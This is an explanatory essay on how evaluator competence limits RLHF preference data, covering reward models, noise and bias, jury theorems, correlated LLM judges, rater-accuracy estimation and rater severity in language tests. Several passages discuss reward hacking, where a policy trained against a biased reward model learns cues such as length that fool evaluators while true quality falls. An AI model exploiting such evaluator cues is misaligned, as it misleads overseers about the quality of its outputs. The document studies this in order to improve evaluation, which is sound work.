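# How an evaluator's competence limits the preferences it can supply

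## What evaluators supply and what it means for them to be competent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good output but people can compare two outputs and say which is better. The method became widely known with ChatGPT, and developers now combine it with newer training on tasks that a program can check. People also make this kind of judgment to test which of two finished models gives better answers.

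An evaluator is any person or model that scores an output or picks the better of two. Evaluators often know less about the subject than the comparison requires. For example, a part-time worker may have to choose between two proofs or two answers about a drug dose. Whether training on such choices improves the system depends partly on the evaluator's skill and partly on what happens to the choices afterwards.

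### From a label to a trained model

The process starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. A worker sees a prompt (the user's request) with two answers and marks a preference, for instance on a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. That one bit is the preference label. The label is relative, so if both answers are wrong, it records only which one the worker found less bad.

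Next, developers fit a reward model to many such labels. This is a language model with an altered last layer, so that it outputs a single number, a score $r$, for a prompt and an answer. The usual recipe assumes that the probability of an evaluator preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' reward scores determines the probability that an evaluator prefers one to the other. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

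That expression has no term for truth. Suppose 70% of evaluators prefer a fluent, invalid proof to a clumsy, valid one. The best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in favour of the invalid proof, and more labels from similar evaluators only make that estimate more precise.

The last step optimizes the policy, the model under training, against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rejection sampling is a cruder method in which the policy writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and developers train it further on the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-N sampling involves no training; the system generates N answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Direct preference optimization, a popular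 shortcut, trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. All these methods favor the kinds of answers that won the comparisons, and with enough selection the score can keep rising while true quality falls.

The labels come from crowdworkers, who are paid by the task and have no particular training in the subject; from specialists such as physicians or programmers; and from LLM judges, which are large language models prompted or trained to compare answers. Developers lean towards LLM judges because they cost less. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label less than a cent. People still shape what an LLM judge rewards, since they write its instructions. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, a model picks the better of two answers using a principle that people wrote.

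Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. The rule does not account for what the evaluator knows. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on reward models, reports that its human annotators were not expert in every kind of mathematics and coding problem. Purely human labelling did worse than labelling by people and LLMs together, and the gap was widest on items with an objective answer.

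### When a label can be mistaken

A label can be wrong only if there is a fact it could misstate. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers ask annotators to do three different jobs, often without noticing which one they are asking for.

One job of annotators is to extend the judgment of a system's designers to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. The right label is then whatever the designers would have chosen. OpenAI used annotators this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

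Annotators can also supply evidence about facts that do not depend on the designers' opinion. For a question such as whether a dose is toxic, the designers want annotators who know the subject. But for a question about a community, like whether most of its members would find a remark offensive, a representative sample will do better than a panel of scholars.

Under the authority model, the annotators' choice counts because of who they are. They act as a small legislature, drawn at random from the public, to which the designers have delegated a decision. They can choose unwisely, but there is no correct answer to check their choice against.

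Subject expertise therefore matters where labels serve as evidence about facts. It also matters under extension if the designers want to get the facts right. Coyne notes that annotators should then be people who can track the facts, regardless of how well they guess the designers' views. If researchers who cannot follow a proof required annotators to agree with them 75% of the time, they would select for skill at matching their own judgments rather than skill at checking proofs.

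An evaluator needs no expertise to say which of two jokes amused them, because the question is about their own amusement. But an evaluator who can't follow two proofs can only say which looks more convincing, and a proof can look convincing without being valid.

Even an evaluator's opinion of a joke may be less informative than it seems. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people asked for an opinion often produce one on the spot. It cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart gave close to random answers on some issues. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent annotators from existing data on AI outputs, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A shift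 that large suggests that the inconsistent annotators leaned in one direction. Teaching them the subject would not obviously help, because they lacked a settled view.

Medical advice mixes taste and fact, because one answer has both a tone and a dosage. Coyne assigns tone to extension and dosage to evidence, and recommends collecting separate labels for each. An experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests what a combined label would hide. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians' ratings of accuracy, completeness and potential harm differed clearly between chatbots, while the laypeople liked them all about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

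Fifteen raters is a small sample, and the lay panel was young, with a mean age of about 25. The laypeople were also rating qualities like clarity and trust, and they may have been right about those. Their ratings are decent evidence of whether a patient can follow the answer but very poor evidence of whether the answer is safe. A single "which is better?" label from them would have combined the two, with no way to separate them afterward.

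Separate labels help, but tone and fact overlap more than the scheme allows for. How urgent an answer sounds is part of its tone, but whether that urgency is warranted is a clinical question, and the physicians in the experiment rated it as one. Someone must also decide how to weigh clarity against accuracy. Coyne accepts that this weighting is a further judgment, and that designers must decide again whether extension, evidence or authority should govern it.

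### Competence and its stand-ins

Where a fact does settle the matter, competence is how well an evaluator's judgments track true quality on a given kind of item. For pairs of outputs it is a probability:

$$c_k = P(\text{evaluator prefers the better output} \mid \text{pair of kind } k)$$

A value of 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, the evaluator is being fooled more often than not.

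The subscript $k$ matters because two evaluators can perform about equally well on one kind of task and very differently on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 LLM judges on several collections of paired answers. On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences between chatbot answers, Llama 3.3 70B matched the human label 84.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%, excluding ties. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same two judges scored 66.4% and 96.4%.

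Measuring $c_k$ requires ground truth, a verdict from an answer key or a senior expert that everyone agrees to treat as correct. Ground truth is expensive and sometimes unobtainable, so developers instead use experience, credentials, agreement with other raters, and confidence, which are easier to observe.

Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, tested several of these at once. They showed 30 photographs of chronic wounds to 481 German health professionals and asked whether the skin was macerated (softened by long contact with fluid). People with more than five years' experience were right more often than newer staff (80.4% against 73.1%), but experience no longer predicted accuracy once the analysis controlled for qualifications, confidence and the other characteristics. A qualification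 in wound care or dermatology did predict accuracy (85% with one, 73.2% without). All the measured characteristics together explained only 24% of the variation between people. Certified wound experts wrote the answer key and kept only images on which they all agreed, so the test may have favored people with the same training, and it left out the hard cases.

That qualification was close to the task, whereas general standing in a field is a weaker guide. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports six workshops in which 123 experts in medicine, ecology and biosecurity rated one another's expertise and then estimated quantities from their own fields. The ratings tended to follow years of experience and, less steadily, publications and degrees. They also closely matched people's ratings of themselves (a correlation of 0.85), even in workshops where most participants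 were strangers who had heard a one-minute introduction. The correlations between status and accuracy were mostly weak, none was statistically significant, and nobody could have picked the best estimators by reputation. However, with 13 to 25 people in a workshop and at most ten questions each, the study could easily have missed a moderate link, and most of the correlations favoured the higher-status experts.

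Agreement is harder to interpret. Among the wound assessors, the more accurate group also agreed more: qualified staff had a kappa of 0.53 and unqualified staff 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists with similar training used a shared rubric (written criteria for rating) to score 360 LLM answers about mental health. Their intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when raters give the same items the same scores, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. But in interviews each psychiatrist set out a coherent clinical philosophy that accounted for their scores, so each may have been competently measuring something real, even though they disagreed.

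High agreement, conversely, can overstate competence, because raters can share a mistake. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for LLM judges, which researchers usually validate by checking that their scores correlate with human ones. If the human ratings were poor, the correlation proves little. The criteria also vary between studies. Of three papers that used LLM judges on the same well-known set of summaries, one gave its judge no definition of "fluency" and another used its own.

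Confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy in the wound data, where the more confident half scored 84.2% and the less confident half 75.4%. It is a worse guide when cases are harder. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns diagnosed 65% of easy cases correctly and 40% of difficult ones, but their mean confidence fell only from 6.34 to 5.41. Confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy on the easy cases and 2% on the difficult ones. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a small dermatology study, suggests this happens because doctors need the same knowledge to judge the diagnosis and to judge how far to trust it. Confidence can also mislead on particular items. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*,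 about 35% of participants gave the right answer on one lesion, with a mean confidence of 6.33 out of 10, while 70% were right on another, with a mean confidence of 7.21.

### Reliable but wrong

Measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with how scores relate to the thing scored, distinguishes two properties that a good evaluator needs. Reliability is the extent to which repeated or parallel judgments agree, and validity is the extent to which judgments measure the quality they are meant to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error reduces reliability, while systematic error, which goes in the same direction every time, reduces validity.

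A judge that always prefers whichever answer appears first is perfectly reliable, because it gives the same verdict each time the same comparison is repeated. But if the better answer comes first half the time, the judge's competence is 0.5.

Norman and colleagues found milder versions of this judge among real models. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, yet their choices between first and second position departed from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points respectively. Some of that repeatability came from running every model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output. People can also be consistent but wrong. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", when the designers meant something closer to "supportive", will pass any test of consistency.

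Reliability gets more attention than validity because it is easier to check. Checking reliability takes only a second round of judgments, while checking validity takes ground truth or an argument. For this reason, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns researchers against treating consistent ratings as valid ones.

### How much competence, on which items, for how much optimization

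Whether crowdworkers, physicians or LLM judges are "good enough" depends on which items they judge and how their preferences are used. A more exact question is what minimum competence $c_k$ they need on items of kind $k$ for optimizing a policy by a given amount to still raise its true quality.

Developers prefer to collect labels on the outputs of the model they are training, so as the model improves, evaluators see new and often harder pairs. An evaluator who scored 0.8 on the clumsy proofs of an early version may score near 0.5 on the polished proofs of a later one.

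How much harm a mistaken label does depends on how much optimization follows it. If a person is choosing between two finished answers, the most a mistake can do is leave them with the worse one. But a training run makes thousands of small adjustments towards whatever the reward model scores highly, which can include any feature that reliably fools the evaluators.

Two evaluators with the same competence $c_k$ can supply different preferences. Suppose each is right on 80% of pairs, but one makes random mistakes through tiredness or haste, while the other is wrong exactly when the worse answer is longer. A reward model fitted to a great many of the first evaluator's labels would be nearly right, but one fitted to as many of the second's would be biased toward longer answers.

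## Errors that average out and errors that do not

Some standard results in statistics show which mistakes average out when labels are pooled, and how accurate raters must be for their pooled verdict to be reliable.

### Incompetence as noise

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap in quality into a probability of preference, can also describe how skilled an evaluator is. It needs one more number, $\beta$:

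$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(R_i-R_j)/\beta)}$$

Here $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the true qualities of two outputs. If output $i$ is better than output $j$ by 1, an evaluator with $\beta = 0.5$ prefers it 88% of the time and one with $\beta = 5$ only 55%. So $\beta$ measures one form of incompetence, the inability to see small differences.

This form of error does little harm given enough labels. A reward model fitted to them recovers $R/\beta$ instead of $R$, and dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) assumes noise of exactly this kind and proves that it changes a constant factor in the achievable quality, but not the rate at which quality grows with the number of comparisons.

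A cruder model supposes that some fraction $\epsilon$ of labels flip at random, regardless of the gap in quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for direct preference optimization:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label as given}) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

The numerator subtracts what the flipped labels contribute on average, and the denominator restores the scale. According to the guide, most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%. A rater who is right 60% of the time has $\epsilon = 0.4$, so the denominator is 0.2 and the correction magnifies random fluctuations fivefold. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information.

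Neither model allows for an evaluator who is reliably wrong. In Bradley–Terry, no value of $\beta$ gives the worse output more than a half chance of being preferred. Both models also depend only on the gap in quality between the two outputs, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Letting $\beta$ vary between prompts would account for that, but modeling a bias requires a separate term.

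Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models an evaluator who sees true quality plus a lasting bias towards some visible feature plus fresh noise at each judgment. Carried over to pairs, with a feature $x$ and a bias of size $b$, the model becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{(R_i - R_j) + b\,(x_i - x_j)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before. With enough labels, a reward model that can detect the feature recovers $R + bx$, up to scale. More labels from the same evaluators don't make $b$ any smaller.

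It isn't always obvious which errors average out. Tiredness, for example, may cause consistent errors as well as random slips. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state while they work can push their preferences in a consistent direction on certain prompts, and that raters who work under the same conditions can share this bias. The reward model would then probably learn it.

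### What a majority can repair

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on pooled judgment in 1785. Suppose that one of two alternatives is correct and that each voter independently picks it with the same probability $p$. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty if $p$ is above one half, but falls toward zero if $p$ is below one half. If 101 independent raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right about 2% of the time.

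Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value, shows how fast the improvement comes. The expected share of correct votes is $p$, and the majority fails only if the actual share falls short of that by at least $p - \tfrac12$. With $n$ votes,

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \exp\!\left(-2n\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

Collecting $n = \ln(1/\delta) \,/\, 2(p-\tfrac12)^2$ labels guarantees an error of at most $\delta$. For an error of 1%, that means 231 labels from raters who are right 60% of the time or 15 from raters who are right 90% of the time, a ratio of $(0.4/0.1)^2 = 16$ before rounding. Raters at 51% would need about 23,000. The bound is conservative. An exact calculation gives roughly 130 labels at 60% and 5 at 90%, so the real ratio is even larger.

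Developers usually collect one or a few labels on each of many pairs, and rarely hundreds on one pair. Fitting the reward model pools these labels. Whether errors average out then depends on how many labels fall on pairs that the model treats as alike, and on how often the raters are right on those pairs.

Adding less skilled raters can also lower accuracy. One expert who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two raters at 60%, which is right 79% of the time. The best rule for independent raters weights each vote by $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the rater's probability of being right. That gives the expert a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.4 each, so the expert always decides.

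Independence is harder to satisfy. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, explains that raters who never confer can still make the same errors. They may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts, or worked in the same hot room.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that we cannot justify assuming both that judges err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Across criminal cases in general, judges are plausibly right more than half the time, but their errors are correlated because a witness who lies convincingly fools all of them. Within a single case, the witnesses and evidence are fixed, so no shared factor varies and the votes can count as independent. But then nobody can tell whether the judges are more likely to be right than wrong, because that depends on whether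 the evidence is misleading, which one could know only by knowing whether the defendant did it.

### Two types of rater with the same average

Suppose type A raters are right 60% of the time on every pair. Type B raters rely on a visible cue, such as which answer is longer. The cue points to the better answer on 60% of pairs, where they are right 90% of the time, and to the worse answer on the other 40%, where they are right 15% of the time. Their average accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.6$, the same as type A's.

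Pooling separates the two types. The table shows how often a majority is right, assuming that raters err independently once the pair is fixed.

| Raters voting | Type A, all pairs | Type B, cue helps | Type B, cue misleads | Type B, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 60.1% |
| 101 | 98% | almost 100% | almost 0% | 60.0% |

Eleven type B raters are in effect almost unanimous, but they are still wrong on four pairs in ten. *Jury Theorems* gives a version of the jury theorem for cases like this, where competence varies with the circumstances. As the number of voters grows, the accuracy of their majority vote approaches the share of cases in which voters do better than chance, plus half the share in which they do exactly as well as chance. For type B raters, that limit is 60%.

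A reward model fitted to each type's labels learns something different. Say that in every pair the better answer leads by one unit of quality, and that one of the two answers leads by one unit of the cue. The reward is $w_q \times \text{quality} + w_c \times \text{cue}$, and the two weights have to reproduce the raters' choices. When cue and quality agree, type B raters choose the favored answer 90% of the time. When they conflict, the answer with the cue wins 85% of the time. So

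$$w_c + w_q = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20, \qquad w_c - w_q = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.73$$

and therefore $w_c \approx 1.97$ and $w_q \approx 0.23$. The cue gets more than eight times the weight of quality and wins whenever the two conflict. Type A's labels give $w_q = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ and $w_c = 0$. That is a weak signal, but it points the right way on every pair.

Training then changes the pairs, because a policy rewarded mainly for the cue will produce more answers that have the cue and little else. If the share of misleading pairs rises from 40% to 70%, a single type B rater is right only 37.5% of the time, and the majority vote of a large group of them is right only 30% of the time. Type A raters are still right 60% of the time, and pooling their judgments still improves accuracy.

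All this depends on the learner being able to detect the cue. If a learner could represent only quality, the better answer would still win 60% of type B's comparisons, and the learner would fit the same weight of 0.41 as it would from type A, so type B's mistakes would act only as noise. Language models can represent most of the surface features that a person might notice, so developers can't count on such mistakes averaging out.

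### How many raters a panel is worth

Correlation between raters' errors gives a way to measure how much a panel's votes overlap. If $n$ raters' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the panel's average error is $\sigma^2\left[\rho + (1-\rho)/n\right]$. A panel of independent raters would have the same variance if its size were

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

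This effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many raters we add. In the worked example, the correctness of any two type B raters has a correlation of 0.56, because they do well and badly on the same pairs. Eleven of them are equivalent to 1.7 independent raters, and a million are equivalent to fewer than 1.8.

In a starker case from Arbuzov, twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9, perhaps because they had the same training, reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging still cuts their random noise to 0.29 of a single member's. The panel's scores therefore look much steadier than any one member's but are almost as biased.

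LLM judges on a panel often make the same errors, so those errors don't fully average out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer key for the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, 9.1% of its verdicts were wrong.

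Some of this overlap could come from items that are hard for everyone or have no correct answer. Kohli's simulation used disagreement among the 100 people to account for difficulty, which explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer bands. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. Ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets. The human estimate treats people as interchangeable, but it fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy and AI labels are biased.

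More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right on 91–93% of the same kind of comparison, but they tended to make the same mistakes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

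A larger effective number of judges doesn't guarantee a better verdict. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weak ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without the others. The formula describes the variance of an average, not how often a vote will be right. It can even mislead about the trend, because a new fault that affects only a minority of the judges can lower the measured correlation while making the majority's decisions worse.

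The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different model families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling e-commerce data, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. Its panel of 21 configurations did better than any individual judge, but was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. In Kohli's panel, the gap between same-family and cross-family correlations was only 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different families.

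Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a drop in correlation can achieve so little. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept a given false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that only to 8.2%, whereas halving each judge's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same pattern when they read verdicts from models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the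 activations it rose slightly.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If developers knew each rater's accuracy, they could give the better ones more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate that accuracy from the labels alone. They studied a medical setting in which several observers record facts about a patient whose true condition nobody knows for certain.

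It may seem impossible to grade raters without a key, but agreement rates contain the information if errors are independent. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. The first two agree on 66% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the last two on 54%. For independent raters, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product $a_1a_2$, where $a = 2p - 1$ is a rater's margin over chance. The three agreement rates therefore give three equations in three unknowns:

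$$a_1^2 = \frac{a_1a_2 \times a_1a_3}{a_2a_3} = \frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08} = 0.64$$

So $a_1 = 0.8$ and the first rater's accuracy is 90%, calculated without an answer key. Only the sign remains undetermined, because three raters who were wrong as often as these are right would agree at the same rates. To choose the sign, one has to assume that raters mostly beat chance.

With more raters and gaps in the data, the usual method works by repetition, which Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, set out for radiologists reading scans:

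1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer key, with a probability attached to each answer.
2. Score every rater against that key. Raykar and colleagues keep two scores per rater, one for items whose true label is "yes" and one for those whose true label is "no".
3. Work out the key again, giving more weight to raters who scored well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

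Raykar and colleagues designed their model to stop a crowd of novices from outvoting one expert. It works if the novices' mistakes are scattered. The model assumes that, once the true label is fixed, raters err independently and equally often on every item with that label. Raykar and colleagues concede in footnotes that neither assumption is quite true, because some radiologists are better at particular kinds of lesion and almost all spot an advanced cancer.

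Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time on every pair is grouped with two type B raters, who share errors. The expert agrees with each of them on 58% of pairs, and they agree with each other on 79%. From these rates, the same equations estimate the expert's accuracy at 60.5% and the type B raters' at 88%. The type B raters are actually right 60% of the time, and 88% is how often they follow the cue. The equations in effect treat the cue as the correct answer and count the expert's departures from it as errors.

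The damage was milder in Kohli's data. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the main dataset, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority, and raised the score on another dataset from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their accuracy on items with known answers added only 0.2 points on the main dataset, so the shortage of independent information was a bigger obstacle than poor estimates of which judges were accurate.

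More detailed models of rater error help only up to a point. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, which multiplies each rater's ability by a number for how easy the item is, so that everyone's accuracy falls towards 50% on hard items. But on a misleading item, accuracy falls below 50%. If all the raters give the same wrong answer, they produce the same data as raters who all find the item easy.

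Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each judge's score can be written as the answer's true quality plus an error. Adding any quantity to each answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, so no analysis of the scores can tell the two situations apart. If every judge gives long answers two extra points, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were two points better. Distinguishing the two cases requires either an extra assumption or something outside the panel, such as a proof checker or a trusted expert.

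One partial check for shared errors doesn't require an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give judges a claim and its opposite, such as a sentence that puts 61 below 72 and another that puts it above. If two judges accept both sentences, they must share an error. But the check misses the error if both judges accept the false sentence and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

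### A minimum on each kind of item

Raters used for training should therefore be judged by their competence $c_k$ on each kind of item $k$, rather than by their average accuracy. Each $c_k$ has to be above one half, and the number of labels needed grows as $1/(c_k-\tfrac12)^2$. Raters who are right 95% of the time on four-fifths of items and 20% on the rest average 80%, so for a single decision they are clearly a better choice than raters who are right 55% of the time on everything. But with unlimited independent labels, the 55% group's majority approaches 100% accuracy, while the other group's stays at 80%, with all its errors on the remaining fifth of items, where an optimizer can find them. The 55% group does need many labels, since Hoeffding's bound requires 922 to bring the error on one kind of item down to 1%.

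It is hard to decide how finely to divide the items. By Dietrich's reasoning, one can always keep dividing until the raters do worse than chance on some class, such as proofs whose one mistake is well hidden. No rater could therefore meet a standard that required doing better than chance on every possible class. A workable standard has to cover the kinds of item that the learner can tell apart and the policy can produce, and that list grows as the policy improves.

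Raters who are right less than half the time can still supply useful labels. If developers know that raters are right only 15% of the time on some recognizable kind of item, they can reverse those labels and get labels that are right 85% of the time. To learn the raters' accuracy, developers need trusted labels for each kind of item. With 100 trusted pairs, the estimate for a rater whose true accuracy is 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, just enough to distinguish that rater from one who guesses at random. At that rate, twenty kinds of item would need 2,000 trusted pairs.

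Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use a small trusted set to estimate more accurately how often a model fails. From this set they estimate how often an LLM judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms, with separate rates for items on which the judge is more or less confident. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tried. But sorting by confidence would not have exposed the type B raters if the cue made them as confident when it misled them as when it helped. To expose them, someone would have to suspect the cue and sort the trusted pairs by it.

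## What examinations and language tests show about expert and non-expert raters

Examination boards have the trusted verdicts that most developers of AI systems lack. A senior examiner marks a sample of scripts, and the board compares other examiners' marks with the senior examiner's. Researchers can therefore give the same scripts to experienced examiners, teachers, recent graduates and people with no degree, and measure how far each group's marks differ from the senior examiner's. Language testers have made similar comparisons with essays and recorded speech. They also use a statistical model that separates a rater's harshness from the candidate's ability.

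### Harsh raters and inconsistent raters

Two raters can agree completely about which of two essays is better and still give them different marks, because one rater is stricter. The many-facet Rasch model puts a number on that strictness. The language tester Thomas Eckes sets it out in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009):

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - d_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

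The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives candidate $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on task $i$. The right side contains the candidate's ability $\theta_n$, the task's difficulty $d_i$, the rater's severity $\alpha_j$, and a threshold $\tau_k$ for how hard it is to score $k$ rather than $k-1$. All four are in logits, the units of log-odds.

If the four terms add up to zero, the rater is equally likely to give the higher or the lower of the two scores. With a rater who is one logit more severe, the log-odds fall to $-1$, so the chance of the higher score falls from 50% to $1/(1+e) \approx 27\%$. With a rater who is two logits more severe, it falls to 12%.

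Severity has to be estimated from the scores. If at least two raters score each essay, and the pairs of raters overlap, a computer program can search for the abilities, difficulties and severities that best reproduce all the scores. It can then calculate a "fair score" for each candidate, which is the score a rater of average severity would be expected to give.

Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, fitted the model to a German-language test for foreigners who want to study at German universities. Twenty-nine raters had scored essays by 1,359 candidates, and 31 raters had scored recordings of 1,348 candidates, with two raters for each performance. All the raters were experienced specialists in German as a foreign language, and the test's organizers had selected, trained and monitored them. Their severity on the essays still ranged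 over 4.26 logits, about a third of the range in the candidates' ability. If an average rater were equally likely to give a candidate either of two adjacent levels, the most lenient rater would give the higher level about 89% of the time and the most severe about 10%. The range for speaking was 2.85 logits.

These differences in severity affected results. One candidate, who had two lenient raters, averaged 4.50, just enough for the top level, but had a fair score of 4.03. Another, who had the most severe rater of all, averaged 4.33 and missed the top level, although their fair score was 4.65. Correcting for severity would have changed the level of 13.5% of candidates in writing and 17.1% in speaking.

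Severity matters much less when raters compare outputs instead of scoring them. If rater $j$ sees each output's quality minus a constant $\alpha_j$, the constant drops out of the comparison:

$$(\theta_A - \alpha_j) - (\theta_B - \alpha_j) = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

This works only if the same rater judges both outputs. If one rater scores A, another scores B, and developers derive the preference label from the two scores, the label also reflects the difference in the raters' severity.

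When a rater compares A with B, inconsistency doesn't cancel out, because the rater's random errors on A differ from those on B. A bias towards a feature that A has and B lacks doesn't cancel out either. Nearly all of Eckes's raters were consistent, keeping close to their own standard, whatever it was.

The evidence on bias is harder to interpret. In writing, 37.9% of the combinations of rater and criterion produced scores clearly out of line with the rater's overall severity, for instance because a rater was unusually strict about language but not about whether the essay dealt with the task. If that extra strictness were fixed, it would also cancel in a comparison, since it would apply to both essays. A difference in how much weight raters give to language would not cancel, and in the Council of Europe chapter Eckes reports that experienced raters do differ in this way. Some concentrate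 on vocabulary and syntax, others on correctness or fluency.

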